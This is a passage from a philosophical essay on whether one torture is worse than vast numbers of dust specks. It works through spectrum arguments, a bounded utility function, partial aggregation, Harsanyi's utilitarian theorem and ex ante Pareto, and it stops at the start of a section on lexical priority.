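It follows that some number of specks is worse than one torture. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, proves that the version with durations is valid, and the proof for numbers of people is the same. Anyone who prefers the specks must therefore reject a premise. Yudkowsky is right that people who choose the specks while accepting every step have circular preferences, but Nora doesn't accept every step.

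### Where Nora's chain breaks

Suppose each harm is one percentage point milder than the last and affects 100,000 times as many people, as in the general form of the argument by Bentham's Bulldog.

| Intensity | People | Nora's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.0010 |
| 0.99 | 100,000 | −0.9802 |
| 0.98 | 10 billion | −0.9800 |

The first step makes things much worse, but the second makes them very slightly better. With 100,000 people suffering, the fraction in Nora's formula is already about 0.99, so adding more people can raise it by only about 1%, too little to offset the drop in intensity.

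A chain that adds people more slowly reaches milder harms. But every later world in it has to be worse than the single torture at the start, so the chain can never include a harm milder than 1/1001, or about 0.001. For Nora, more than a million people suffering a harm of intensity 0.001 is worse than one torture, but no number of people suffering a harm of 0.00099 is. A harm at this limit is still almost a billion times as intense as a speck.

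Which premise fails depends on what "slightly milder" means. In *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox*, Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve compare the chain to Zeno's puzzle in which Achilles never catches the tortoise, because whenever he reaches the place where it was, it has moved a little further ahead. If the steps can keep shrinking, a chain can go on forever without reaching the mild harms. In *Still Lives for Headaches*, Schönherr (2017) attributes the same point about chains that approach a limit to John Broome.

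Carlson separates the two readings. On the first, for every harm there is *some* slight reduction that enough extra people would outweigh. Nora accepts this. With a million sufferers, a reduction of less than about 0.1% will do, and with a trillion, less than one part in a billion. Her steps must keep shrinking, so they never add up to the distance from torture to a speck, and the second premise fails. On the second reading, the reduction has a fixed size that works at every stage. Steps of that size eventually reach a speck, so Nora must reject the first premise.

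Carlson finds the second reading just as plausible as the first, and adds that people can probably distinguish only finitely many levels of pain. So the comparison with Zeno does little to help Nora. She has to accept that there are two noticeably different pains, one slightly milder than the other, where no number of people suffering the milder pain is as bad as some particular number suffering the worse one. For example, she would rather have any number of people suffer at 99% of the intensity of torture than have 100,000 people tortured.

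This is harder to accept than her original preference for specks. One could try to avoid it by keeping all the steps and giving up transitivity, as Rachels does. Norcross illustrates the consequence with a runaway trolley that the driver can send down one of three tracks. The first track leads to one death, the second to a million broken legs and the third to ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, one of the other tracks would have been better whatever the driver does.

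Pummer argues that giving up transitivity doesn't remove the awkward step. His example trades intensity against years of pain, but the argument works equally well for numbers of people. At each intensity, we can ask whether some number of people suffering that harm would be worse than one torture. The answer is yes for torture itself, because two tortures are worse than one, and no for specks, by assumption. So the answer must change from yes to no at some slight drop in intensity between them. Nora's answer changes between 0.001 and 0.00099. Anyone else who prefers any number of specks to one torture has a similar point, whether or not they accept transitivity.

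A defender can reply that arguments of this form are untrustworthy. The oldest example is the *sorites*, in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with a single hair is not bald. Pummer describes a closer parallel, which he credits to Caspar Hare. A person starts with a full head of hair, and each step adds a great many hairs but confines them to a slightly smaller area. No step seems to make the person bald, yet the person ends up with a bare scalp except for an extremely dense ponytail growing from one square inch at the back.

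The ponytail example shows that a series of plausible steps can lead to a false conclusion even when each step adds more of something to compensate, but it doesn't show that the conclusion about specks is false. As Pummer points out, nobody who understands the word "bald" would deny that it applies to the person with the ponytail, while many people who understand "worse" think that enough mild pains are worse than torture.

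### What the preference costs

Under Nora's formula, torturing any number of people is at most 1,001 times as bad as torturing one. She therefore prefers a 1 in 1,100 chance that ten billion people are tortured to the certainty that one person is, even though the gamble leads to about nine million tortures on average.

Her concern for each person also depends on how many others are suffering. Once a million people have a speck, the next speck matters to her about a millionth as much as the first did, and the same is true of tortures. This is strange, because the last victim feels the same pain as the first.

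Pummer takes from Hare an example that makes this sort of view look even worse. If a coin lands heads, a person dies at once. If it lands tails, the person suffers a very long period of pain before death. Someone offers to add a candy bar if the coin lands heads, in exchange for multiplying the period of pain if it lands tails. It seems obvious that some multiple would make this a bad deal. But if the badness of pain levels off as its duration increases, and the original period is long enough, the deal is good whatever the multiple.

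The same happens to Nora with numbers of people. Suppose a coin is tossed, and heads means one speck while tails means that more than about 10¹⁸ people suffer torture. Nora would let any number of further people suffer torture on tails to remove the speck on heads.

Bentham's Bulldog objects to the idea behind Nora's formula. Every speck could be bad and their total badness still limited if the first had a badness of 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on. But then the badness of a speck in one person's eye would depend on how many people in distant galaxies have specks in theirs, which is hard to believe.

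The essay also borrows an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Preventing everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe seems better than an unimaginably small chance of preventing one torture. If that holds regardless of what happens in other galaxies, then making the first choice in every galaxy is better than making the second in every galaxy. With enough galaxies, the second choice would almost certainly prevent at least one torture, so some number of minor pains is worse than a torture.

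Nora accepts the first step and rejects the second. Offered a choice between one speck and a 10⁻¹³ chance of torture, with nobody else suffering, she takes the chance. But if the same choice arises in each of 10¹⁴ galaxies, taking the chance everywhere leads to about ten tortures, with an expected utility of about −0.0099. A speck in every galaxy has a utility of about −10⁻¹², so she prefers the specks. Her preference between the two options in one galaxy depends on what happens in the others.

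She can reply that a speck hurts its victim exactly as much in either case but lowers the utility of the whole world by a different amount, and the axioms let her care about that in any pattern she likes. This reply shows that she is consistent, but it gives no reason to care about suffering in that pattern.

The worst of these results come from the number 1,000 in the formula rather than from preferring specks. If Nora used 100 billion instead, she would still prefer any number of specks to one torture, but eight billion tortures would be 7.4 billion times as bad as one. If a million people were already being tortured, one more would count 99.998% as much as the first. She would break the chain at a 1% reduction in intensity only when about ten trillion people were suffering.

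But her preference for specks also becomes weaker, because enough specks are now almost as bad as a 10% chance of torture. If she raised the number above a trillion, enough specks would outweigh the torture. So a defender of specks can treat suffering as almost additive in populations the size of today's, but not in much larger ones.

### Other defences of the specks

Some philosophers draw a line between kinds of harm instead of letting the badness of every harm level off. Dorsey (2009) argues in *Headaches, lives and value* that no number of headaches is as bad as the loss of a good life. As Schönherr explains the view, any harm that interferes with a person's "global" projects, such as a career or a marriage, is worse than any number of harms that don't.

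Schönherr objects to Dorsey's view with the case of Bob, who wants to become a trombonist. One button gives Bob headaches that make the trombone too loud for him, so he takes up the flute, his second choice. The other gives everyone in the world headaches that stop just short of interfering with their projects, which for some people means severe pain for most of the year. On Dorsey's view, one should spare Bob. Moving the line between the two kinds of harm doesn't help much, because some harm will always fall just above it and another just below, and it is implausible that one instance of the first is worse than a billion of the second.

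Nora doesn't have to make a claim this strong. With 100 billion in her formula, she agrees with almost everyone that two people with a harm just below the line are worse off together than one person with a harm just above it. She disagrees with them only when the numbers are enormous.

In later work, Voorhoeve questions whether specks should count against torture at all. Nobody may let a stranger die to get rid of their own headache. According to Voorhoeve, a claim to headache relief is therefore irrelevant when it competes with a claim to be saved from death, and so are a million such claims. Headaches still count against other minor pains. Schönherr replies that what people may do for themselves is a poor guide to what a third party should do. A man may be allowed to save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a doctor who can help only one of them should save the stranger, as the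 man himself can recognize.

Voorhoeve's rule doesn't produce a utility function if one uses it to rank worlds two at a time, because the ranking is circular. Neighbouring harms in the chain are close enough to count against each other, so each world, with a large enough number of the milder harm, is worse than the one before it. But specks don't count against torture, so the last world is better than the first. Nora satisfies the axioms because, at some step in the middle of the chain, she treats no number of the milder harm as worse.

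A commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog defends choosing the specks with an analogy from physics. A trillion low-frequency radio waves cannot knock an electron loose, though a single gamma ray can, and the commenter argues that dust specks and torture likewise activate different nerve fibres and put the brain in different states. But enough radio waves carry more energy than one gamma ray. The analogy helps only if the badness of suffering works like the power to free an electron rather than like energy, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

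### Can anyone judge such large numbers?

Each side also tries to explain away the other's intuitions. Norcross points out that Temkin's hangnail would last about 32 million years if the chain had a life for each letter from A to Y. Two years of torture in a life that long is proportionally the same as 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years, and nobody can imagine a hangnail lasting even a few decades. Temkin replies that the chain might need only about twelve steps, like the colours of the spectrum, which would shorten the hangnail to 8,192 years. Norcross doubts that twelve small steps could lead from a hangnail to torture.

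Bentham's Bulldog adds that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, so their feelings about 3^^^3 specks are very weak evidence. The essay also argues that general principles deserve more trust than judgments about particular cases. If intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will seem wrong in about ten of them. But a principle can be right in almost every case and still fail to support the chain, because the chain requires every step to hold.

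By contrast, in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"*, Voorhoeve (2008) attributes the appeal of the individual steps to a mental shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to ignore it and decide by the other. Someone who compares water at 200 degrees with water at 199.99 may disregard the hundredth of a degree and look only at the number of people. Voorhoeve concludes that such preferences deserve suspicion.

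Large numbers are a problem for the chain too. In Yudkowsky's version, the second step already involves 10²⁰⁰ people. With 100 billion in her formula, Nora rejects a 1% step only when about ten trillion people are suffering. If nobody can picture 3^^^3 specks, nobody can picture ten trillion people in agony either. Omar could answer that he accepts each step because every sufferer counts the same, however many others there are, so he doesn't need to picture them. That argument is better, but it assumes a constant loss per speck, which makes the chain unnecessary.

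## Can VNM utilities be added up across people?

The axioms can't settle the dispute between Nora and Omar, because they govern only how one agent ranks lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore warned that nothing in their theory allows us to compare different people's utilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that sums across people follow from the axioms plus a premise about what is better for everyone. That premise also gives the best argument for choosing torture over dust specks.

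### Why one can't simply add

Suppose Nora and Omar will spend an evening together. The table gives each of them a utility of 1 for their favourite evening and 0 for their least favourite.

| | Play | Film | Wet walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Omar | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0 |

The film has the highest total. But Nora's preferences fix her utilities only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can multiply them all by ten. The play then has a total of 10.7 and the film 9, although neither person's preferences have changed. The ranking of the totals depends on the units of each person's utilities but not on the zero points, since adding 50 to all of Nora's utilities adds 50 to every total.

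Making both scales run from 0 to 1 assumes that Nora and Omar have the same amount at stake. Nora may have looked forward to the play for months, while Omar hardly cares how he spends his evenings. His utilities would be the same even if he cared a great deal, because they represent only his own ranking of gambles.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, where welfare is how well a person's life goes for them. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects. As Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), Bentham never explained why one should add, and John Stuart Mill did not explicitly say that he was adding. Someone could agree that only welfare matters but combine people's welfare differently, for example by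 giving more weight to those who are worse off.

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises:

- each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms;
- the overall ranking of lotteries, from a moral or social point of view, satisfies them too;
- *ex ante Pareto*: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

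"Ex ante" means the last premise compares people's prospects before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. Harsanyi took the rankings to be preferences. Greaves and Broome prefer to read them as rankings of what is better for each person and what is better overall, but the mathematics is the same on either reading.

It follows that the overall ranking has a VNM utility function of the form

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

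where u₁, …, uₙ are the individuals' VNM utilities and the weights are positive numbers.

The proof is short for two people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version that uses fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each of them has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is *s*. The overall utility is 1 if they each get a banana and 0 if they each get a coconut. What is the overall utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

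Compare two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann an apple, Bob a strawberry | both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Writing U(x, y) for the overall utility when Ann gets x and Bob gets y, we have

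½U(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½U(apple, coconut) + ½U(coconut, strawberry),

and therefore

U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry).

This is Fishburn's coin-toss test for additive utility, applied to people instead of the parts of an outcome. Ex ante Pareto guarantees that an agent will pass this version, whereas nothing guaranteed this for sun and sandwiches.

For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the two options are equally good for him as well, so they are equally good overall. Hence U(apple, coconut) = aw, where w is the overall utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. In the same way U(coconut, strawberry) = sv, where v is the overall utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. So

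U(apple, strawberry) = wa + vs.

### The missing weights

If both get bananas, the formula gives w + v = 1. Beyond that, the premises require only that both weights be positive. Suppose we can give either an apple to Ann (a = 0.6) or a strawberry to Bob (s = 0.8), and the other person gets a coconut. With equal weights, the strawberry scores higher, 0.4 to 0.3. If Ann's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, the apple scores higher, 0.36 to 0.32. Both rankings satisfy all three premises.

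Harsanyi's result is sometimes stated as a plain sum, without weights. That version is also correct, because one can multiply each person's utilities by their weight in advance. But then the choice of units already settles how much each person counts. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi showed at most *weighted* utilitarianism.

Counting everyone equally requires knowing when a gain for Ann is as large as a gain for Bob. In his other main argument, from 1953, Harsanyi imagines an observer with an equal chance of being any member of society. This gives everyone the same weight, but it assumes from the start that the observer can compare being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry.

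Broome instead assumes that people's welfare can be compared and uses the theorem's conclusion to say how, as the philosopher Nebel explains in a comment on an online introduction to the theorem. When we judge that a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Bob, we are also judging that it is the larger benefit. On this view, the weights are always equal because the units are chosen to make them so, but somebody still has to judge which benefits count for more.

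### Ten trillion people

The argument for choosing torture over dust specks requires very little comparison between people. Suppose ten trillion (10¹³) people face two options. Under the first, each of them gets a speck of dust in the eye. Under the second, nobody gets a speck, but one of them, chosen by a fair draw, is tortured for fifty years.

Each person is choosing, for their own sake, between a certain speck and a 10⁻¹³ chance of torture. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, so the chance amounts to an average of about 0.16 milliseconds of torture. Suppose everyone prefers the chance of torture to the speck. The intensities used earlier make a speck a trillionth as bad as torture, and therefore ten times as bad as this risk.

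The rest takes three steps.

1. The draw is better than the specks for everyone. By ex ante Pareto, it is better overall.
2. By impartiality, torturing any one of these people is exactly as bad as torturing any other. Independence then allows us to replace every possible victim in the draw with the same person, say the first on the list, without making the draw better or worse. So the draw is exactly as good as the certain torture of that person.
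3. By transitivity, one certain torture is better than ten trillion specks.

Adding more specks makes things worse for some people and better for nobody, so one torture is also better than 3^^^3 specks. This argument relies on what one person would choose for themselves. Unlike the chain argument, it doesn't require anyone to compare two slightly different agonies or imagine ten trillion people in pain.

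Even without impartiality, there must be at least one person whose torture is better than specks for all. If every possible torture were at least as bad as the specks, independence would make the draw at least as bad too. If we add impartiality and assume that people all weigh specks against torture in the way just described, Harsanyi's theorem yields Omar's utility function.

### Which premise must Nora reject?

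Nora is impartial, and her preferences satisfy independence and transitivity. Her formula gives the draw a utility of about −0.001 and the specks a utility just above −10⁻¹², so she chooses the specks, even though all ten trillion people would rather enter the draw.

Some people may be too cautious to accept a 10⁻¹³ chance of torture to avoid a speck. But if their preferences satisfy continuity, they would accept some smaller chance, and the argument then works for a larger group. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, calls this premise *Risk Tolerance* and notes that it is one half of the continuity axiom. Yudkowsky's group of 3^^^3 people is large enough for the argument to work even if people are very cautious. Nora has to reject ex ante Pareto unless people refuse every chance of torture, or nearly every one.

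She can still accept a Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain. If nobody is better off in one world than in another and somebody is worse off, her formula ranks the first world lower. She departs from what is better for everyone only when there is risk.

Kowalczyk describes a less exotic case with the same structure. A cruise ship has sunk. One passenger is on a desert island and will soon die of dehydration, while the other n − 1 are on a second island and will each get a migraine. You can take your water to only one island. If you go to the first, the castaway survives with a migraine. If you go to the second, everyone there will be fine. You can't see who is where because of fog, and each passenger is equally likely to be the one on the desert island.

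Going to the desert island gives every passenger a migraine for certain, while going to the other island gives each a 1/n chance of death and otherwise no harm. If n is large enough, the other island is the better prospect for each passenger, and they would all vote for it.

### The case against ex ante Pareto

Whoever is on the desert island, someone is there. A person who thinks that no number of migraines outweighs a death knows already that, if the fog lifted, she would go and save the castaway. Why should it matter that she can't see the castaway's name? Kowalczyk calls the principle behind this thought *Statewise Dominance*: if you should take one action rather than another however the uncertainty is resolved, you should take it before the uncertainty is resolved. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue against ex ante Pareto along these lines in a 2013 chapter titled *Decide as you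 would with full information!*

In Nora's case, everyone prefers the draw only because nobody knows who will lose, but someone certainly will. That person will suffer for fifty years so that others can avoid a blink, and having had good odds will be little comfort.

This is a coherent position, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already prefer the specks. Omar would still choose the torture if he were told the victim's name, so deciding as he would with full information gives him no reason to change his mind. People who prefer the specks can learn from the argument which principle to give up.

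Certainty itself can't be what matters to Nora either. Suppose each of the ten trillion people faces a separate 10⁻¹³ risk of torture, instead of the single draw. The expected number of victims is still one, but there is now about a 37% chance of none. Nora's expected utility barely changes, and she still prefers the specks by a wide margin. As the Allais choices showed, an agent who satisfies independence can't treat the step to certainty as special.

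The main consideration on the other side, which Kowalczyk gives, is that whoever violates ex ante Pareto makes a choice that she can't justify, when she makes it, to anyone it affects. If Nora imposes the specks, each of the ten trillion people can complain that she has made their prospects worse, and she can't reply that she did it to improve someone else's, because she made everyone's worse.

Concern for equality is another reason to reject ex ante Pareto. In the first coin toss for Ann and Bob, they end up equally well off or equally badly off (if a and s represent equal benefits). In the second, one always does better than the other. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the first toss, but the principle requires indifference because each person has the same prospects in both. Similarly, specks for everyone leave everybody equal, while the draw leaves one person far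 behind the rest. A defender of the principle can answer that people were equal in the draw too, because they all had the same chance, and that this kind of concern for equality leads to choosing what is worse for every person.

Peter Diamond's 1967 fairness objection to Harsanyi challenges only the second step of the argument. Diamond argued that when only one person can have a good, tossing a coin for it can be better than simply giving it to someone, even if it makes no difference who gets it. If so, a draw for torture may be better than picking a victim, and the second step fails. But Diamond's preference violates independence, so Nora can't share it unless the descriptions of her outcomes include how the victim was chosen. Anyone who agrees with Diamond but keeps ex ante Pareto still has to prefer the draw to the specks, even though someone will be tortured as a result.

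The principle faces more trouble when people disagree about probabilities. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, describes an "ex post" approach, which bases the overall ranking of lotteries on people's preferences about outcomes but not about lotteries, because democratic principles may require us to defer to what people want but not to what they believe about the odds. Broome also reports a theorem that if everyone's preferences and the overall ranking satisfy expected utility theory, and the overall ranking respects ex ante Pareto, then the people and the overall ranking must all assign the same probability to every event. People seldom agree to that extent, so Harsanyi's premises usually conflict.

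Broome also objects to the ex post approach. The value of an apparent outcome, such as a refreshing swim with friends, depends on the chance of getting cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning. If every outcome involves further uncertainty like this, there is no point at which to stop deferring to people's beliefs, though Broome suggests that whole possible worlds might provide one. This doesn't help Nora with the specks, because everyone in the example knows the odds and agrees about them.

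Rejecting ex ante Pareto therefore has a real drawback, and the best reasons for rejecting it in other settings don't apply here. The remaining objection is that the draw would end with someone being tortured, and that this is worse than any number of specks, but that is the judgement the argument was meant to test.

### When the risk falls on someone else

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, finds a related conflict between two intuitions. It seems wrong to cure many people's headaches when one could save a life instead, yet it seems fine to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure their headache. But someone who does this for enough people will probably end up killing one person and curing a great many headaches.

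In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), Horton gives a risk-based argument against all *partially aggregative* views, on which enough people's paralysis can outweigh one death, but no number of migraines can. In *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021), Wu retells the argument with three cases, in which a "zillion" stands for some very large number.

- You can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, but there is a one-in-a-zillion chance that somebody else will die.
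- A snap will cure a zillion headaches, but one person, picked at random from a zillion others, will die.
- You walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives a different person one ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end of the corridor, someone draws a ticket, and its holder, if it has one, dies.

Partial aggregationists say that you should snap in the first case, since people take such risks whenever they drive to the chemist for a friend's aspirin, but that you must not snap in the second. Pressing any one button in the corridor seems exactly like the first case, and pressing them all exactly like the second. So on their view, you should press each button but must not press all of them.

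The people with headaches are not the people at risk, so this argument doesn't rely on ex ante Pareto, and rejecting that principle doesn't avoid it. Nora has to deny that a button in the corridor is like the snap in the first case. She would snap for a single headache if nobody else were suffering. But in the corridor, with a zillion headaches around her, she presses no buttons, because curing one more headache hardly changes her utility, while each ticket adds as much risk of death as the last. If she had pressed every button but the final one, she would press that too, because only one headache would be left. As with the specks in distant galaxies, her choice about one person depends on how many others are suffering elsewhere.

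Wu defends partial aggregation differently. He first shows that risk is not essential to Horton's argument. Suppose a partial aggregationist would rather save 20 arms than one life, 20 fingers than one arm, and one life than any number of fingers. She knows in advance that she will face three choices between islands.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | She saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
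| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening she has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If she had made the opposite choices, she would have saved twice as many of each, or two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers.

Wu concludes that the principles that lead from single choices to sequences of choices are at fault, and offers independent reasons to doubt them. One reason is that they also conflict with preferential gaps like Nora's between the play and the phone call. Someone with such a gap between coffee and tea may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. Each choice is permissible, but the opposite choices would have given her the same two drinks and two more dollars.

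The comparison is fair when the choices are merely permitted. The islands case is worse because the partial aggregationist is *required* to make each of the three choices that together save half as many. Wu compares being required to make choices that lead to a bad result with having cyclical preferences, but many readers will think that a person with such preferences has already made a mistake.

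Kowalczyk's own puzzle raises a similar problem for these views without assuming that anyone tolerates risk. Without rescue, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and 1,000,000 people on island C will each lose a finger. Fog hides your position. You are equally likely to be next to A with B further off, next to B with C further off, or next to C with A further off, and you can't reach the third island. A partial aggregationist who prefers saving B to A, C to B and A to C should head for the more distant island wherever she is. But everyone has a one-in-three chance of rescue under either plan, and heading for the nearer island spares them a stressful wait, so that plan is better for everyone.

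Some partial aggregationists respond by applying their view to people's expected harms, and others by applying it to the harms people would actually suffer in each possible situation. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that both methods are right, the first when there is no real conflict between people's claims and the second when there is known to be a conflict. Nora needs neither method, because she ranks the three rescues in one order. Both plans therefore give her the same three results with the same probabilities, and she heads for the nearer island to avoid the delay.

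### Does VNM utility measure welfare?

Utilitarians add up people's welfare, which can differ from the VNM utilities added up in Harsanyi's theorem. This difference challenges Harsanyi's view that the theorem supports utilitarianism.

Suppose Ann and Bob are ill, and every extra year of healthy life would add the same amount to their welfare. Both are cautious about gambles. Their VNM utility is the square root of the number of healthy years, so each is indifferent between nine years for certain and a coin toss between 36 years and none. A doctor can give one of them 36 years and the other none, or give each 16.

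| | Total welfare (in years) | Total VNM utility |
|---|---|---|
| 36 years and 0 years | 36 | 6 |
| 16 years each | 32 | 8 |

A utilitarian who measures welfare in years prefers the first option, but Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, is higher for the second. His formula adds the square roots of each person's welfare, so an extra year counts for more if it goes to the person with fewer years. Philosophers call this kind of view *prioritarianism*, and many of its defenders regard it as a rival to utilitarianism.

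To get utilitarianism, one also has to assume what Broome calls *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, the claim that one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them higher expected welfare. The four axioms neither imply this hypothesis nor rule it out. If it is true, the utilities that represent what is better for Ann measure her welfare, up to a choice of unit and zero. Her caution would then mean either that later years do her less good than we supposed, or that she misjudges what is good for her. If the hypothesis is false, a gamble can be worse for her than a certain outcome with the same expected welfare.

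The economist Amartya Sen pressed this objection in the 1970s. He granted that social utility is a sum of individual VNM utilities if Harsanyi's premises hold, but denied that people who talk about welfare have to mean VNM utility. He argued that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", because it starts with no independent measure of welfare and so can't show that the good is the sum of people's welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to act like a utilitarian and refuse the name, which he called a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves observes that this reply misses Sen's question, which was why VNM utility should count as welfare at all.

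In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), Weymark added that even whether Harsanyi's social ranking is a sum of utilities depends on how we represent people's preferences. Suppose we represent Ann's and Bob's preferences by the squares of their expected utilities, which put all lotteries in the same order. Harsanyi's social ranking is then given by the sum of the square roots of these numbers. Ann's and Bob's preferences and the social ranking are unchanged, but the formula is no longer a sum of the numbers that represent their preferences. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it settled the dispute in Harsanyi's favour.

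### Two replies to Sen

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, respond to Sen from his own starting point, a measure of welfare defined independently of VNM utility. They consider a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare. Assuming that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and ex ante Pareto, they prove that the welfare numbers must be VNM utilities.

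With two people the idea is simple. Let x be Ann's welfare and y Bob's. The utilitarian ranks sure outcomes by x + y. By Harsanyi's theorem, some sum f(x) + g(y) gives the same ranking, where f and g are Ann's and Bob's VNM utilities with the weights built in. Moving an amount d of welfare from Bob to Ann leaves x + y unchanged, so it must leave the other sum unchanged too:

f(x + d) − f(x) = g(y) − g(y − d).

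The left side doesn't depend on y, and the right side doesn't depend on x, so both must be the same for all x and y. Equal steps in welfare therefore always bring equal steps in VNM utility. If the functions are continuous, both are straight lines with the same slope. (Fleurbaey and Mongin also need people's welfare to vary with enough freedom. If Ann's welfare could never change without Bob's, the argument wouldn't start.)

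Suppose the doctor tosses a coin to decide which patient gets the 36 years. For Ann, the toss has an expected utility of 3, while 16 years for certain have a utility of 4. The same is true for Bob, so by ex ante Pareto, 16 years each is better than the toss. But the utilitarian who counts years prefers either result of the toss to 16 years each, because 36 is more than 32, so by independence she must prefer the toss. She must therefore either give up ex ante Pareto or stop measuring welfare in years.

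Fleurbaey and Mongin think it would be strange for Harsanyi to deny that his premises apply to a utilitarian. They are right about Harsanyi, but a utilitarian who counts years could answer that the patients are too cautious for their own good, and that ex ante Pareto should be based on what is good for them rather than what they prefer. This answer accepts Bernoulli's hypothesis about the patients' good but rejects it about their preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin present their result as an answer to Sen, not as a proof of utilitarianism, and it yields only weighted utilitarianism.

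Greaves questions whether Sen's independent measure of welfare exists. Her example is a team that has to move cubic packages through doorways. A package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide if "twice as big" means twice the width, but not if it means twice the volume. People's ordinary use of "bigger" settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not which of these meanings is right. Greaves thinks the same was true of "well-being" before the 1940s. People could often say which of two lives was better for the person living it, but their use of the word did not determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Broome likewise doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another.

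If so, Harsanyi was giving the vague word "welfare" a precise meaning and then proving something about welfare in that sense, rather than confusing it with VNM utility. Physicists similarly had to decide what "mass" should mean after relativity distinguished two quantities that Newton's followers had not. Greaves grants that Harsanyi should have said he was doing this.

There are other ways to make the word precise. If welfare is happiness, one could count the smallest differences in happiness between two states, provided that there are only finitely many, or look for something in the brain that happiness turns out to depend on, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. One could also derive a scale from a list of features of a life, if any such list is separable. Greaves finds each of these doubtful, but she needs only the weaker claim that past usage did not single out any one of them.

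Her diagnosis of the word "welfare" is convincing, but it doesn't change the choice the doctor faces. Given how Ann and Bob rank their own gambles, Harsanyi's premises with equal weights favour 16 years each. Depending on the scale used to measure welfare, this can be called maximizing total welfare or giving priority to the worse off. Anyone who thinks the doctor should give one patient 36 years has to reject a premise or change the weights, whatever "welfare" means.

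The same holds for the dust specks, because the argument about ten trillion people doesn't depend on amounts of welfare. It depends only on how each person ranks a guaranteed speck against a small chance of torture. If people are more cautious about such gambles than their welfare warrants, and would accept a chance of at most 10⁻²⁰, the argument requires 10²⁰ people instead of 10¹³. Sen's objection may keep Omar from calling his sum a sum of welfare, but it doesn't help Nora defend choosing the specks.

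## Can torture be infinitely worse than a dust speck?

Nora would rather let any number of people get a speck in the eye than have one person tortured for certain, but she would accept a chance of torture below about one in a trillion to prevent a single speck. Her colleague Petra would not accept any chance of torture, however small, just to prevent a single speck. Both choose the specks in Yudkowsky's problem, but only Petra violates the continuity axiom.

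Let A be a world with no harm, B the same world with one speck, and C the same world with one torture. Petra ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C. Continuity then requires some p strictly between 0 and 1 at which pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. When p is 1, the mixture is A, which Petra prefers to the speck. At any lower value, the mixture includes a chance of torture, so she prefers the speck, even if p is 0.999999999999. No value of p makes her indifferent, so her preferences violate continuity.

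If utilities are real numbers, torture cannot be infinitely worse than a dust speck, because however bad torture is, a small enough chance of it lowers expected utility by less than one speck does.

If torture has a utility of minus infinity, expected utility theory can't rank a small chance of torture above a large one. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) gives the example of a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but they carry a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 chance of a fatal reaction. The doctor should obviously use the safest. But if death has a utility of minus infinity, multiplying it by any positive probability still gives minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected utility and the theory ranks them equally.

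### Lists instead of numbers

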